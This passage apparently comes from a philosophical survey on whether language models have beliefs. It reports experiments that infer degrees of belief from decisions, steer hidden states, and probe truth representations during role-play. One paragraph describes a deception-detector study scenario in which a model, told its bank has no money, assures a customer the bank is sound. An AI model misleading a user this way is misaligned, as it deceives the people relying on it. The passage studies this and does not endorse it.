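| Representationalist | A belief, if an internal state that meets the criteria helps to produce the probability | A belief, if the report depends on that state |
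| Deflationary | How text of this kind tends to continue | How a person or a character would answer such a question |

### Sixteen questions and one number

The interpretationist test is the easiest to run because it needs only behaviour. Smolin and Wilder, whose method of inferring a model's degree of belief from its answers was described earlier, ran the test in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

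Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers put 16 questions to the model about each one, in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the rest came in three framings:

| Framing | Example | When a neutral decision-maker says yes |
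|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | At 33.3% or more |
| Cost | Missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one | At 33.3% or more |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient is sick, lose 1 if not | At 33.3% or more |

Each framing also had versions equivalent to 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. If $P_j$ is the probability of a yes to decision $j$, their model is

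$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = a_j + b_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b_j > 0$$

Both logarithms are log odds, which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and rise as the probability rises. The slope $b_j$ determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and $a_j$ moves the point at which yes becomes more likely than no. $a_j$ and $b_j$ stay the same for every patient, and only $z$ differs. When the model is asked for a probability, the number it states varies around $z$.

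One of their cases was a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose the model's degree of belief that he has kidney disease is 0.2, which has log odds of −1.39. Suppose also that $b_j$ is 2 for both of the decisions below, and that the model follows its instructions, so that it is equally likely to say yes or no exactly at the required probability:

| Decision | $a_j$ | Log odds of yes when $z$ = 0.2 | Probability of yes | Probability of yes when $z$ = 0.4 |
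|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 10% | 4.39 | 4.39 − 2.77 = 1.62 | 84% | 97% |
| Bet 1 point to gain 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 − 2.77 = −1.38 | 20% | 64% |

An observer doesn't know $z$ but can estimate it from the model's answers. If the model recommends screening, declines the bet and states a probability of 18%, then $z$ is probably near 0.2, and the observer can use that value to predict the other answers.

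Requiring $b_j$ to be positive makes $z$ look like a belief, because a higher $z$ must then always make a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any pattern of answers if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough. The predictions didn't noticeably improve when the researchers allowed more flexible curves, or two hidden numbers instead of one.

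They fitted the predictive model on some cases and tested it on others, predicting the 13 decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and those answers from the decisions. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For yes-or-no answers, this is the AUC. For the most capable of nine language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

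The most capable models were also predictable in situations the equation had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two framings in two domains, then predicted answers to the third framing in the third domain, and the AUC for these models was still close to 1. An observer could, for example, use a model's decisions about kidney patients to predict its bets on werewolves.

For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers achieved together. In weaker models it was a much poorer summary. This result is more favourable to self-reports than one might expect from the low correlations between stated confidence and token probability, but here the models were estimating a fact about a patient or a player, not whether their own answers were right.

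This is good evidence that capable models pass the interpretationist test on one-off decisions of this kind, but it leaves the representationalist question open. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model could have worked out a new estimate each time and compared it with the threshold. Similarly, two doctors who use the same risk formula will make matching decisions without sharing a state of mind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results show belief, and they take no position on whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

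### Competing answers in the hidden states

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for beliefs in the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model received questions with a misleading claim attached, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat" (the maker is Nissan). The models reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

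To see which answer was stronger inside the model, the researchers took a hidden state from the reasoning and inserted it into another run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, the hidden state counted as containing Nissan. Let $\psi(h, b)$ be 1 if answer $b$ comes out of hidden state $h$ in this way and 0 if it doesn't. The Belief Dominance of $b$ is the average over all positions $i$ and layers $\ell$ of the reasoning $g$:

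$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

If Nissan comes out of 50 of 100 hidden states and Fiat out of 20, their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and the difference of 0.3 favours Nissan. (In practice, the researchers used only a range of middle to upper layers and the positions where at least one of the answers came out.) The table gives the median difference between the right answer and the wrong one:

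| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the wrong answer in a harmless sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributes the wrong answer to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes the wrong answer to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Makes the claim and tells the model to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Makes the claim and tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

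The models' answers change more in response to a claim than to a mere mention, and more in response to an encyclopedia than to Reddit, as we would expect of beliefs.

The researchers also strengthened the answer a model had not chosen by adding, at intervals during the reasoning, a hidden state that contained that answer. This shifted the logit margin between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same.

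This is some evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use is met, but it is less clear that what the model uses is a belief. "Nissan" is a concept, and only a statement such as "Nissan makes the Infiniti QX" can be true or false. A model that is ruling out Fiat also has Fiat in its hidden states, although averaging over the whole text should reduce this problem. The effect of telling the model to trust the user is especially ambiguous, because the instruction may have changed what the model believes, or the model may be preparing to give the answer it was told to give.

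In a further experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked whether models can monitor their own Belief Dominance. They adapted Li Ji-An and colleagues' labelling task, with 30 example questions and labels for low, middle and high scores. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On the factual questions, the models did clearly better than that. But Singh and colleagues, whose other controls concerned moral labels and injected thoughts, predicted the same labels with a linear classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names, the subject of the question and the wrong answer:

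| Label predicted | Llama | Classifier | Gemma | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the right answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Dominance of the wrong answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier's input didn't include the rest of the prompt, so it had no information about whether the source was Britannica or Reddit. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are. Comparing its accuracy with the models' is somewhat unfair because it learned from many more examples than the 30 they had, but the labels are evidently predictable without any later hidden state.

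Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also inserted a state for the wrong answer while Gemma was labelling factual questions. Gemma then called that answer's dominance high for 47% of questions, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that changing a model's representation of one of the names would also affect its labels if it were guessing them from the names. Their control removes most of the support for self-monitoring but doesn't affect the steering result, which didn't depend on the model's reports.

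### A model playing Aristotle

A model that normally answers "Yes" when asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun will answer "No" when asked to play Aristotle. The probability of "No" may then be close to 1, and the character may say he is certain.

For interpretationists, a model's denial that the Earth moves while it is playing Aristotle is weak evidence of what it believes, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. The model might think the Earth stands still and want to tell the truth, or it might think the Earth moves and want to play its part. The second hypothesis explains more of the model's behaviour, since it also predicts that the model will give the modern answer when the role-play ends. But if we only wanted to predict the next line of the dialogue, the simplest method would be to ask what Aristotle believed.

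Representationalists can check whether the model's internal representation of what is true has changed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with truth probes and behavioural tests, using characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. When they created the character with a prompt, with examples in the prompt, or by fine-tuning on example texts, the model's statements changed but its representation of truth changed little. Open Character Training, a method for giving a model a lasting personality, shifted this representation modestly, most clearly in the larger model. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, produced a large and broad shift.

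The first result fits the deflationist view, since it is what we would expect of role-play. But it also suggests that saying something in character differs from representing it as true, and this difference couldn't exist if there were nothing more to a model than its outputs. That conclusion depends on the probes measuring truth, and the trouble with negations shows that we can't assume they do.

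The result also contrasts with the one for Belief Dominance, which an instruction in the prompt could shift considerably. The studies used different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference supports the suspicion that Belief Dominance partly measures which answer the model is preparing to give.

Role-play isn't always this easy to recognise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a part, and that what they seem to believe changes easily with context. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it works for a bank that has run out of money, and the model then assures a customer that the bank is sound. We could call this a lie only if the model believed the story, and it may have taken the story as fiction.

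### Two answers that don't fit together

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that Jamie is a werewolf, but answers no when offered a bet that would win 2 points if she is and lose 1 if she isn't. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the two answers seem incompatible.

Smolin and Wilder found many such mismatches in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. In the equation, this is a difference in $a_j$. If a model becomes more likely to accept than refuse only when $z$ exceeds 0.65, and $b_j$ is again 2, it will accept the bet on Jamie 39% of the time at $z$ = 0.6 and 82% of the time at $z$ = 0.8. We can still predict its refusals from its degree of belief, and we could describe it as cautious about betting, as many people are. An interpretationist would have to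 stop attributing the belief to the model only if its bets had no regular relation to its other answers. In the strongest models, the effect of framing largely disappeared.

For a representationalist, the mismatch could arise in two ways. The model might have the same internal state under both framings but apply different thresholds to it, which would satisfy coherence. Or the bet might produce a different state, leaving no single state that could count as the model's belief about Jamie. The outputs could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to read the state under each framing with the same probe, then change it under one framing and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

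A deflationist would say that talk of bets prompts cautious text and talk of probabilities prompts confident text. This may well be how the framing effect arises, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same cases come out as more likely under every framing, which a degree of belief does explain.

### Which entity holds the belief

When a model playing Aristotle denies that the Earth moves, the belief might belong to the model, to the character, or to the instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Philosophers have proposed all three, and Smolin and Wilder suggest choosing among them partly by testing whether the answers of one predict the answers of another.

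They tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases per domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, without having to give a number. The researchers then continued from each piece five times and asked for a probability. The reasoning affected the probabilities, since answers that followed the same piece were more alike than answers that followed different ones. Which piece the model had written typically accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a case.

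Starting from the same transcript, one run might focus on Jamie's silence and arrive at 60%, while another focuses on her vote and arrives at 30%. Answers from one run helped predict decisions in another, but answers from the same run as the decision were usually better predictors, sometimes by a lot. In these two models, part of the belief seems to come from the weights and part to form during a single conversation.

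Herrmann and Levinstein don't require beliefs to be stable over time, and think it too early to say how stable a model's should be. A shift during reasoning doesn't count against belief, because people also change their minds by thinking something over. This departs from the standard Bayesian account, on which a degree of belief should change only with new evidence, since a model's own reasoning adds no evidence about Jamie. But because of such shifts, a probability read after one piece of reasoning describes, at most, what that instance believes. If instances disagree widely, their average may be a probability that none of them would have given.
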